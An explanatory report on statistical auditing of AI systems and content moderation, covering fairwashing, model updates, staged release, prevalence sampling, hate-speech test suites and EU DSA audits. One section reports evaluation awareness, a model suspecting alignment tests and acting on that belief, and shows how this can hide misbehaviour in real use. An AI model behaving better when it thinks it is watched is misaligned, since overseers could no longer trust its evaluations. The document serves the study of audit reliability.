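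Even a private dataset may not help an auditor detect falsified answers. If equal shares of the men and women in it are labelled as qualified, an owner who falsifies answers to equalise selection rates will tend to bring them closer to the labels, so the false answers will look accurate. The auditor is most likely to detect the falsification when equal selection rates would conflict with many of the labels.

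Another remedy is to hide the auditor's queries from the owner. The two agree on a large set of cases, and the owner records the system's answer to every one. The owner then sends a digital fingerprint of the full set of answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching database entries without revealing which ones. An owner who wants to cheat has to falsify answers across the whole set.

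Godinot and colleagues calculated how much this would help catch an owner trying to hide half of a model's bias. With 50 canaries, the chance of catching an owner who hid racial bias in predictions of reoffending rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech model with a small gap between language groups, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, partly because the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases.

These figures assume that an owner who can't see the queries would falsify enough answers to erase the whole gap, to be safe. An owner who erased only half of it would still pass about half the time, and the auditor would be no more likely to catch it than in an ordinary audit. The method also can't expose an owner whose system behaves well on the agreed cases and badly on everything else.

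An auditor could check for concealment more directly by comparing the answers they receive with those ordinary users receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes checking the auditor's answers against a second, trusted source, which doesn't have to match them perfectly. A system has no ordinary users before launch, so an auditor who suspects concealment should save the answers and repeat the queries from ordinary accounts after launch.

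### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently in tests without any instruction from its owner. Models now very commonly recognize that they are probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own audit had also found the model acting on such a belief in many transcripts.

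If a model can tell when it is being tested, a clean audit result doesn't rule out worse behavior in real use, though this awareness alone doesn't prove that the model behaves worse. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of test conversations but only 5% of real ones. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't. The audit will measure a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, while the rate in real use will be 1.9%, 19 times as high.

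A larger test would not correct for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. If 3,000 cases produce no failures, the usual upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. But if the model suspected a test in 95% of them, only 150 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper bound for that behaviour is about 1 in 50. Even this may be too optimistic, because the scenarios that did not make the model suspicious may have been the ones that gave it little opportunity to misbehave.

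Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations, and report separately on cases where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. With white-box access, they can also try to suppress the internal activity linked to suspicion and run the same cases again. If misbehaviour increases, the original result was probably too favourable. If it doesn't, the auditor can't be sure that the suppression worked, or that it left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

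### Updates after the audit

A company can replace its model after an accurate audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that does this deliberately. As in Yan and Zhang's work, the new model only has to give the same answers as the old one to the audited queries.

The paper proves that if a company's models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing queries protects better than random sampling. With such models, an auditor can't infer the answer to one query from the answer to another. If the auditor has checked 1,000 CVs out of 100,000, the company can change its decisions on the other 99,000. In experiments on common types of model, the more flexible ones allowed more of this manipulation.

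Most updates have ordinary reasons, though, and freezing a model would also prevent improvements. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) examines which updates leave an audited gap in selection rates unchanged. The company tells the auditor what class of models it may switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to look for models in that class with the same gap. In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one such model, and in strong auditing, all of them.

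Strong and weak auditing are both possible if the class contains a finite number of models. If the class has unlimited capacity to fit patterns, strong auditing is impossible, and weak auditing is possible only for some such classes. A company could therefore get several planned versions approved at once, but it can't get advance approval for everything it might build.

A model that preserves the gap in selection rates between men and women can still be worse in other ways. It might select both groups at the same rates as before but choose less qualified people from each, or it might leak people's personal data. An auditor would have to check for each of these problems separately.

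The gap can also change after an audit, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a CV model selects 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women are experienced, an audit will correctly report an impact ratio of 1. If later only 25% of female applicants are experienced, while the share for men stays the same, the model will select 30% of women and 40% of men, and the impact ratio will fall to 0.75.

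Rules on when to repeat an audit vary. According to Cen and Alur, the EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal institutions to review their assessments on a schedule and when a system changes. New York City has only a yearly schedule, so a change made the week after an audit could go unexamined for most of a year.

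*How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) recommends recording, for every test, which changes require running it again. One test checks whether an AI assistant leaks private documents. The tester puts a made-up secret in a private file and a harmless instruction in a public one, then asks a question that will probably retrieve both. The assistant passes if the secret does not appear in an answer, a link or a message to another program. The tester repeats the test whenever the model, the search index or the access rules change.

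An employer that changes only the cut-off score of a CV model can reasonably limit the cost of a repeat audit by recalculating selection rates from stored scores. A model with new weights still needs the full set of tests.

### Harms that appear only in use

Most tests of chatbots start with an empty conversation, but many chatbots now remember their users and adapt to them. After six months, two people may in effect be using different systems, neither of which the auditor tested. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that the resulting harms emerge through interaction and can't all be specified in advance.

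Cha criticises audits for assuming that all members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way. One study found that a GPT model was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to users with women's names. Some users may welcome such suggestions, while others will feel stereotyped. Someone who at first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture may also later find them reductive.

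Cha also cites suicide linked to prolonged chatbot use as a severe harm that tests of isolated prompts might miss. A reply might look acceptable on its own but reinforce a dangerous belief that the user has discussed with the chatbot for weeks.

Auditors could simulate long relationships, but this takes much more work. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. If each case is a relationship of 200 exchanges, the model has to write 60,000 replies, and someone has to judge them in context. A simulated user also can't show how a real person would feel after those exchanges.

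Cha would give users and communities ways to report harm and challenge a system's assumptions about them while they use it. An alternative, a system that learns from each user what hurts them, could unfairly burden minority users, who might have to reveal more about themselves and correct more mistakes.

This is an argument rather than a measurement, so we don't know how much harm ordinary audits miss in this way. User reports also don't provide a standard that a product can pass or fail before launch. They are most useful for finding problems that auditors can turn into tests. For example, if several users report that a chatbot encouraged them to stop seeing friends, an auditor can write long conversations to check whether the chatbot does this.

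Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology trade publication, suggest that failures after testing are common. Kota reports that in VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of those failures reached customers. Across repeated surveys, between 42% and 52% of companies that test before release had shipped an AI agent or feature in the previous year that passed internal tests and later failed in use.

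The respondents were the publication's readers, who may not be typical of companies that use AI. The figures also count companies rather than products, so a company that launched 50 features and had one minor failure counts the same as one whose only product failed badly. Companies that don't monitor their products may not know about their failures, so the true share could be higher.

### What staged release and monitoring can repair

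In a staged release, a company offers a system to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 uses, and the full product will be used a million times a day. A test of 3,000 cases could easily miss the fault. If the company starts with 1% of traffic, the fault will cause about one failure a day, with a 95% chance of at least one within three days. A full release would cause about 300 failures in the same three days.

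Early users also provide real inputs, which addresses several weaknesses of pre-launch tests. The company can see what people do with the product, compare the model's behaviour in use with its behaviour in tests, and replay failures on the next version. An outside auditor can check whether the public gets the same answers the auditor got. Monitoring after the full release can detect changes in the model or its users. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating this monitoring as a continuous statistical test of whether the system still meets its requirements. An e-process would suit this purpose.

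These methods work only if somebody recognises a failure, and a wrongly rejected job applicant is much less obvious than a crashed program. The company also needs records of which version made each decision, and Verma and colleagues list inadequate documentation and logging among the main obstacles to AI audits. Early users may also be unrepresentative. A company that starts with enthusiastic adults won't learn how its product affects lonely teenagers. A two-week trial will also miss any harm that takes six months to develop.

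Some harm can't be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its website, but if it has published the model's weights, it can't delete other people's copies. A staged release reduces the number of people harmed by a fatal error, but it can't undo the deaths that have already occurred. For faults that could cause irreversible harm, the company needs strong evidence that the system doesn't have them before the first user gets access. If the audit can't provide that evidence, the company should narrow what the system is allowed to do or hold it back.

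A problem can also go unnoticed through years of use if nobody measures it. Twitter's photo-cropping model had been running for about two years when users began posting pairs of faces to see which one it would choose. To find the bias, someone had to compare the people the model kept with the people it cut out, because a count of cropped photos would not have revealed it.

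## How do these methods apply to content on platforms?

An auditor of a social network can sample posts before publication (ex ante) or after moderation (ex post), and Sekwenz and colleagues argue that audits under the Digital Services Act should do both. An ex ante sample shows what people are trying to post, including new kinds of abuse. It can also expose weaknesses in moderation before they do much damage, which is why fairness auditors recommend testing early. An ex post sample shows what users see and what moderation missed, but leaves out posts the platform deleted or blocked in the auditor's country.

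### A million uploads

Suppose users upload a million posts in a day, 1% of them break a rule, and moderation removes 90% of the violating posts. The ex ante rate, measured before moderation, is 1%. After moderation, 1,000 violations remain among about 991,000 posts, so the ex post rate is about 0.1%.

Judging the moderation requires both rates, because a platform whose users rarely break the rule could have an ex post rate of 0.1% without removing anything. Comparing the two rates gives the recall, the share of violating posts that moderation removes, which is 90% here.

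The two rates still don't reveal wrongful removals. Suppose moderation also removes 0.5% of the posts that comply with the rule:

| | Break the rule | Comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 9,000 | 4,950 | 13,950 |
| Left up | 1,000 | 985,050 | 986,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ex post rate is still about 0.1%, but precision, the share of removals that are correct, is now only 65%.

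To find these mistakes, the auditor has to follow individual posts. Reviewers can label a sample of uploads taken before moderation, without knowing what the moderation decided, then look up each decision. A random sample of 10,000 uploads would contain about 100 violations, of which the platform would have removed about 90, and about 50 posts it removed wrongly. If the platform keeps the posts it removes, sampling those separately takes less labeling, and 400 of them would give the precision to within about 5 percentage points. Missed violations are harder to count, because a sample of 10,000 posts that stayed up would contain about 10 but could easily contain 4 or 17.

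### Two outside studies

Outsiders can rarely sample uploads, but *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a close substitute, a collection of all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, each captured about ten minutes after posting. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

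The other 20% can't be treated as Twitter's recall, because the data don't distinguish tweets that Twitter removed from tweets that users deleted, and harmless tweets disappear too. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than non-hateful ones, and the confidence interval included zero. In a related comparison, scams were 29 points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets. Twitter's moderation therefore seems to have done little about hate speech in particular. The researchers couldn't observe removals in the first ten minutes, but they easily found explicit violations that were still up when the tweets were captured.

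Bluesky, a smaller network, publishes a stream of all its posts and another of the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used both to build a test set called ModerationBench. They judged 27 of 1,000 random posts (2.7%) to be harmful. Bluesky's service had caught only 12% of those, though everything it flagged was harmful. With so few harmful posts in the sample, the 12% figure depends on a handful of cases.

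They also picked the 1,000 unlabelled posts that most resembled labelled ones, and judged 35% of these harmful. This is an efficient way to find harmful posts that went unlabelled, but because the sample isn't random, it can't be used to estimate how common such posts are across the whole platform.

### What appeals can prove

Appeals also reveal wrongful removals. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone whose posts a platform removes, so the share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals can still provide a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. If the platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it has admitted a mistake, and any wrongful removals that users never appeal would add to the total.

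Suppose a platform wants at most 3% of its removals to be wrong, but it removes a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. Some reversals may be goodwill gestures or responses to new evidence, but the platform still missed its target unless these make up more than 36% of the reversals. Similarly, the number of posts removed only after a user reported them is a minimum for the number of violating posts that the platform failed to catch itself.

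A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform's decisions were right, because the platform can reduce the number by rejecting appeals. The check also needs a target that the platform set in advance. The DSA's reporting rules require platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of automated removals, but they don't require a target or define accuracy. A platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that weren't overturned, and then raise its reported accuracy by rejecting more appeals.

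The authors work for Meta and haven't tried the method on any platform's records, though there would be plenty to use. They cite European Commission figures showing that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

### Matching the sample to the risk

A simple random sample can estimate how common violations are overall. The DSA also covers particular risks, such as harm to elections or to minors, and Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to design a sample for each.

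Language is an obvious way to divide the population, but a post can contain more than one language. A TikTok video may have speech in French, background text in German, hashtags in English and French, and a description in English. The auditor needs a rule for such cases before drawing the sample. The auditor also needs a large sample for each language if violations are rare. Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 random tweets per language, which would include only about 87 hateful tweets at the average rate.

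A sample by country could use the location of the uploader, the location of the viewers or the country the post is about. For a risk to viewers in Slovakia, the viewers' location makes the most sense, but outsiders usually can't see it. Using what people had written in their Twitter profiles, Tonneau and colleagues could work out a country for only about a quarter of users.

Timing matters most for elections. A sample from a quiet month would probably contain few false claims about voting, so the auditor should sample the weeks before each member state's vote. For repeat offenders, the auditor should sample accounts instead of posts. The sample should include accounts the platform hasn't identified as repeat offenders, because the auditor can't tell from known offenders alone how many the platform missed.

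The type of content affects how much work it takes to review and how likely a reviewer is to miss a violation. A reviewer can read a comment in seconds, but a live stream may last for hours and contain a violation that lasts one minute. On some platforms, the violation may be in a hashtag, in text inside an image or in the replies.

An auditor can't sample every combination of categories separately. Twenty-four languages, five content types and four kinds of risk make 480 combinations, and taking 300 posts from each would mean reviewing 144,000 posts. It is more sensible to choose the combinations where harm seems most likely and cover the rest with a general random sample.

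A sample of posts also doesn't show who sees them. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) proposes using simulated users to test what a platform's algorithms show to different people, much like the sock puppet audits of 2014. An auditor could create accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and record which advertisements they receive. The results can depend on small choices, such as how long each session lasts, so the auditor should vary those too.

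### Deciding whether a post breaks a rule

Once the auditor has a sample of posts, someone has to judge each one. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend legal content analysis, which adapts a method from the social sciences. The auditor first writes a codebook that turns a law or a platform's rule into categories with definitions and examples. For illegal content, the codebook lists the legal provisions that would oblige the platform to delete or block a post. Harm to elections has no single legal definition, so the auditor has to write a definition for the codebook.

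The codebook for the Twitter study had three main categories. A tweet was hateful if it attacked a protected group or promoted violence against one, offensive if it was abusive without targeting such a group, and otherwise neutral. Only hateful tweets broke the rule being audited, so much of the difficulty was in distinguishing them from tweets that were merely offensive.

Coders may also need to see the conversation around a post. "Yes, let's do that" is harmless on its own, but not as a reply to a call for violence against Jews. Counter-speech, in which someone quotes abuse to condemn it, can look like a violation if the coder sees only the quotation.

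At least two people should code each post independently, and the auditor should report how often they agree. The percentage of identical answers is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two coders read 1,000 posts and each marks 20 as violations, but they agree on only 10 of those. They still give the same answer for 980 posts, or 98%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

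κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked 2% of posts at random would agree on about 96.1% of them (0.02² + 0.98²). With observed agreement of 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The annotators in the Twitter study reached 0.50 on a version of kappa for more than two coders, and the two main coders of ModerationBench reached 0.81. These figures can't be used to rank the two teams, because the posts and categories differed. A low kappa may result from careless coders, a vague codebook or an unclear rule. The auditor should find out which before using the labels.

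When coders disagree, Sekwenz and colleagues propose that a supervisory team of experts on the risk decide. ModerationBench used a third coder. In the Twitter study, the majority of three annotators decided, and the lead researcher then reviewed every tweet that at least one had called hateful. That review could remove false alarms, but it couldn't find hateful tweets that all three had missed. An expert panel should therefore also check some posts on which the coders agreed.

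### Pinterest's daily estimate

Human coding is too slow for a platform that wants a new figure every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. It measures prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content:

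prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A violating image with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view. This is an ex post measure, since it covers only content that somebody saw, but it rewards fast moderation, because if the platform removes an image after ten views, only those ten count.

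Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless images. Pinterest's safety models already give each item a risk score, sⱼ, and the system draws items with a probability proportional to

Cⱼ × (sⱼ + ε)

where ε is a small number that ensures every item has some chance of selection. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out.

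The sample now contains far too many risky items, so the estimate divides each item's views by its chance of selection, as in the stratified sample of applicants. Views appear in both numbers and cancel out, so each draw ends up with a weight of about 1/sⱼ. Suppose the system makes 1,000 draws:

| | Risk score 0.8 | Risk score 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Violations found | 100 | 3 | 103 |
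| Weight per draw | 1.25 | 100 | |
| Weighted draws | 500 | 60,000 | 60,500 |
| Weighted violations | 125 | 300 | 425 |

Violations make up 10.3% of the sample, but the estimated prevalence is 425/60,500, or 0.7%. The risk score affects only which items the system draws and how much each one counts, so an inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation with badly outdated scores, the confidence interval widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence.

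The example also shows a weakness of the method, which is that a few violations with low scores can have a large effect on the estimate. Three such violations contribute more than the other hundred combined. If the sample had included only one of these three, the estimate would have been 0.37%. Favouring risky items more strongly makes this worse. When the researchers raised the risk score to the fourth power in the simulation, the interval became almost three times as wide. With the normal setting, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations in production as sampling by views alone.

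For each sampled item, Pinterest stores its number of views by country and by part of the site, so one daily sample can give separate estimates for each. An estimate for a small country will still be imprecise if few sampled items were viewed there.

A language model that can read images then labels the items. It receives each item with an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. Pinterest uses a model for a new policy only after it does well enough on expert-labelled examples. People then keep checking a random part of the daily sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the model cut labelling costs by more than 90%. On a score that combines precision and recall, a majority vote of three models came within two points of a single trained reviewer on both policies tested.

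Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential. An outside auditor could check the method from the published description but would need the company's data to check the results.

### How labelling errors distort the result

Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the items, but it can't correct wrong labels. Suppose 0.1% of views really go to violating content. The model recognises 90% of violations (its recall, r) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content (its false positive rate, f). If θ is the true prevalence, the measured prevalence is

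rθ + f(1 − θ) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0019

or 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Because real violations are so rare, more than half of the apparent ones are false.

The errors also make progress look smaller than it is. If the platform halves the true prevalence to 0.05%, the measured figure falls by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to about 0.145%.

As with automated graders of chatbots, an auditor who knows both error rates can correct the result. The formula, known as Rogan–Gladen, comes from medical screening:

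θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f) = (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.001

A small error in f again changes the corrected prevalence a lot. Measuring an f of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 harmless items that people have checked, and even then the corrected prevalence could be from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

The items for validation should come from the same weighted sample. If the model makes more mistakes on popular images, an error rate measured on a convenient set of unpopular ones will be too low for a measure based on views.

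Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards, and its rule of thumb is to correct it once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured prevalence, so the correction would be essential. When the measured figure suddenly rises, staff first relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to experts, to check whether the rise comes from a change in the model rather than in the content.

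### Testing a classifier before launch

Prevalence describes the whole platform, but a team about to launch a new moderation classifier needs to know what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. In 2020, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English test cases for finding these mistakes. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, reviewed earlier research, and chose 29 abilities to test. Eighteen of the tests use different kinds of hate, and the other eleven use harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

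They tried the tests on four models, including two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are some of the shares each product got right:

| Kind of case | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate with letters missing | Hateful | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | Not hateful | 3.8% | 96.2% |
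| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | Not hateful | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Perspective apparently reacted to certain words regardless of what the sentence meant. SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences that negate hateful ones, but only because it rarely flagged anything. A test set with only hateful cases would have missed Perspective's main fault. SiftNinja would have looked like the better product if the test set had contained only harmless cases.

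Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) still found some of these faults when they sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation*. All five services missed too much hate speech that used no slurs and named no group, and they wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. The researchers had only black-box access, so a platform could run similar tests before buying such a service.

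Newer suites cover more languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has tests in ten, though it drops reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models drafted translations, native speakers corrected them, and local experts chose the groups to include, such as people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Three native speakers then labelled the cases, and the researchers kept only those all three agreed on. The models tested performed worst on slang.

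Another kind of test changes the policy instead of the post. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image classifiers follow a policy given to them as text, using 28 policy versions across seven risk areas. A classifier that has only learned what platforms usually ban will fail when a particular platform allows that content.

None of these suites can predict how often a classifier will be wrong in use. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, compared with 0.29% of tweets in the Twitter study. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of hate and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. More than 99% of its flags would be correct on HateCheck, but only about 21% on Twitter. *HateDay* (2024), which used tweets from the same day as Tonneau and colleagues, found that standard academic datasets substantially overstate how well such classifiers work. Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar drop with Google's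 Gemini 3.5, whose precision was 88% on posts Bluesky had already flagged and 55% on random ones.

Before releasing a new classifier, a platform should test it on targeted cases to find faults, then run it on current uploads without acting on its decisions. If the platform only wants to know whether the new classifier makes fewer mistakes than the old one, people need to label only the posts on which the two disagree. Where they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those posts don't affect the comparison. To learn how many violations both classifiers miss, people must also label a random sample of posts that neither flagged.

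### What does not carry over from other audits

A job applicant may rewrite a CV to suit the software, but people who post banned material can test a filter hundreds of times a day. If a platform blocks a word, they misspell it, so a classifier's test results may start to go out of date the day it launches. Strict moderation will also lead some people to stop trying to post banned material, which lowers the ex ante rate. The ex ante sample therefore doesn't show what people would upload without moderation.

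The content on a platform changes daily even if nobody is trying to evade the rules. A war, an election or a football final can change what people post within hours. Tonneau and colleagues studied posts from a single day and warn that the amount and mix of hate speech may vary over time. Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days before raising an alarm, which filters out some noise but delays the response to a sudden change.

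No later event will settle whether a joke was hateful, whereas an auditor of a medical model can often wait to see whether the patient had the disease. The DSA lets users take disputes to independent bodies, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Users choose which cases to bring, so this doesn't mean platforms are wrong half the time overall, but it does show that trained reviewers can disagree about the same post. An audit report should state how much the result would change if the disputed posts were judged the other way.

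Samples collected by outside researchers also shrink over time. Sekwenz and colleagues cite a finding that about 2% of tweets became unavailable each month for the first 18 months, or roughly a third in total. The missing tweets differ from the rest, because platforms delete posts that break their rules and some users delete posts they regret. When Twitter banned Donald Trump's account, researchers also lost access to related data, such as retweets. Outsiders who want to study moderation have to collect posts within minutes and check later whether they are still up, or get the deleted posts from the platform.

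A platform may not have a complete record of violations. Article 8 of the DSA prevents governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post or to search for illegal activity. A platform may scan every upload voluntarily, but an auditor can't assume that it does. A platform that searches carefully may report more violations than one that doesn't, even if it has no more of them. Independent coders can compare the two more fairly by labeling a random sample of posts from each in the same way.

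## What have audits of large platforms found, and what have they missed?

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess their own risks every year and hire an independent firm to audit their compliance. Nineteen services published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. A second round followed in November 2025, and many of the third-round reports came out in late 2026. The reports from all three rounds show how audits work when the law requires them and the audited company pays for them.

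### A duty before launch and a review afterwards

A platform's risk assessment must cover illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, threats to elections and public security, and harm to public health and well-being. Sekwenz and colleagues explain that it must also examine how the platform's algorithms, moderation, terms of service, advertising and use of data affect these risks. The Act then requires the platform to reduce them. A platform must assess its risks every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them.

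This pre-launch assessment is the closest thing in the Act to an audit before release, but the platform carries it out itself. The independent audit covers the period since the previous audit, so people may have been using a feature for a year by the time the auditors report. Auditors must check whether the platform correctly identified the features that needed a pre-launch assessment, and whether it assessed them properly.

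For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to a benchmark by KPMG, itself one of the auditors, only Wikimedia had no negative conclusions in the first round. An overall negative opinion is therefore not very informative, because a platform can get one for a single late report or for endangering children.

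### What the rules demand of a sample

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for audits of large platforms. Auditors must choose the size and method of a sample to minimise detection risk, and the platform may not interfere. The sample must represent the whole audit period. Where appropriate, auditors must also consider changes to the service, personalised algorithms, and groups such as minors and minorities. They must justify their choices in the audit report.

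The regulation sets no minimum sample size. Minimising detection risk, taken literally, would mean checking everything, so auditors must decide how much risk to accept. They need "a high but not absolute level of assurance", and they must state a materiality threshold, the point at which errors are serious enough to affect the conclusion. Suppose an auditor fails a platform if at least 5% of its replies to complaints are late, and accepts a 5% chance of missing such a platform. To pass a platform, the auditor then needs a random sample of 59 replies with none late.

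Detection risk covers only the risk of missing a relevant "misstatement", which means an error or omission in what the platform tells the auditor or in the test environment it provides. An auditor could confirm every figure a platform supplied and still learn little about harms the platform never measured. The rules require tests of the algorithms themselves only where auditors have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary.

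### What the first reports disclosed

Sekwenz and colleagues compared the first risk assessments and audit reports of the 19 services and found large differences in how much they disclosed about sampling. They considered Snapchat's risk assessment the best. Snapchat checks random samples of content every day and reports the share that breaks its rules, with confidence intervals and a 5% margin of error. YouTube has people review random videos to estimate how many violations its systems miss, but did not disclose how many videos they review. TikTok described targeted samples of election content. Meta mentioned "continuous testing" without further detail.

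Even Snapchat's margin of error is ambiguous. If it means five percentage points, a sample of about 385 items is enough for any violation rate, but the result would be nearly useless for a rate of 1%. If it means 5% of the rate itself, measuring a rate of 1% takes about 150,000 items.

The audit firms differed just as much:

| Auditor | Some of the services it audited | Sampling method disclosed |
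|---|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat | Fixed sample sizes, usually 25 items |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress, Amazon | Random samples, larger where the risk is higher |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando | Statistical formulas and the auditor's judgement |
| FTI Consulting | X | Random samples |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia | Non-statistical methods |

Deloitte did not identify the mathematical models it used to set sample sizes, or explain when it relied on judgement instead. It tested a sample of 16 notices in its audit of Zalando, an online fashion shop. Readers can't tell from descriptions like these whether two platforms that received the same conclusion passed equally demanding tests.

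### What 25 clean items show

EY gave the most precise account of its sample sizes. If something happened more than 250 times in the audit period, EY tests 25 cases. If it happened less often, EY tests 10% of the cases, with a minimum of five. When a sample of 25 contains an exception, EY tests at least 15 more.

Suppose a platform sent a million replies to users who had reported posts, and EY found that all 25 replies in its sample were on time. At 95% confidence, the rate of late replies could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%, which is about 110,000 replies. If 5% of replies were late, a sample of 25 would include no late replies 28% of the time.

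Extending the sample to 40 doesn't make the test any stricter, because one failure in 40 is also consistent with a failure rate of about 11%. The test is even weaker for small populations. If EY checks 10 of 100 cases and finds nothing wrong, 24 of the 100 could still be faulty.

A sample of 25 may be enough to test a simple automatic process, such as software that sends the same receipt to everyone who reports a post. Moderation decisions vary much more from post to post, and even a 1% error rate can affect many people. Ruling out an error rate that high takes about 300 cases with no errors. A sample of 25 also allows only about one case for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which is too few to show whether moderation is worse in Maltese than in German. Sekwenz and colleagues complain that EY did not specify which attributes it had tested or which risks they related to, so readers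 can't judge whether the samples were large enough for their purpose.

### Whose standard, and which questions?

Auditors also relied heavily on the platforms' own definitions. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found no instance of EY interpreting the Act for itself in its audit of Facebook. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation.

The Act has rules for users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, for example. Facebook defines this as at least seven violations in a year, and the seventh leads to a 24-hour geographical block. If an auditor accepts this definition, the audit can show that Facebook follows its own rule, but not that the rule is strict enough. The disclosure is still useful because outsiders can now debate the threshold.

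When reviewing risk assessments, most auditors checked whether a platform had scored its risks and linked them to countermeasures, but seldom judged whether the scores were right. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain human biases, which Holznagel reasonably argues is a reason to test them.

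The largest gaps were in areas already under investigation by the European Commission, which enforces the Act against very large platforms. EY reached no conclusion on Facebook's risk assessment, and KPMG reached none on TikTok's. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which both firms belong. The group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

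An ongoing investigation is a weak excuse for skipping an obligation. It is normal for an audit to lack some evidence, and an auditor can limit a conclusion to the evidence it has examined. Holznagel found nothing in the Act that allows auditors to skip obligations under investigation. FTI Consulting showed that auditors can assess such obligations when it reached conclusions about X's risk management while the Commission was investigating it.

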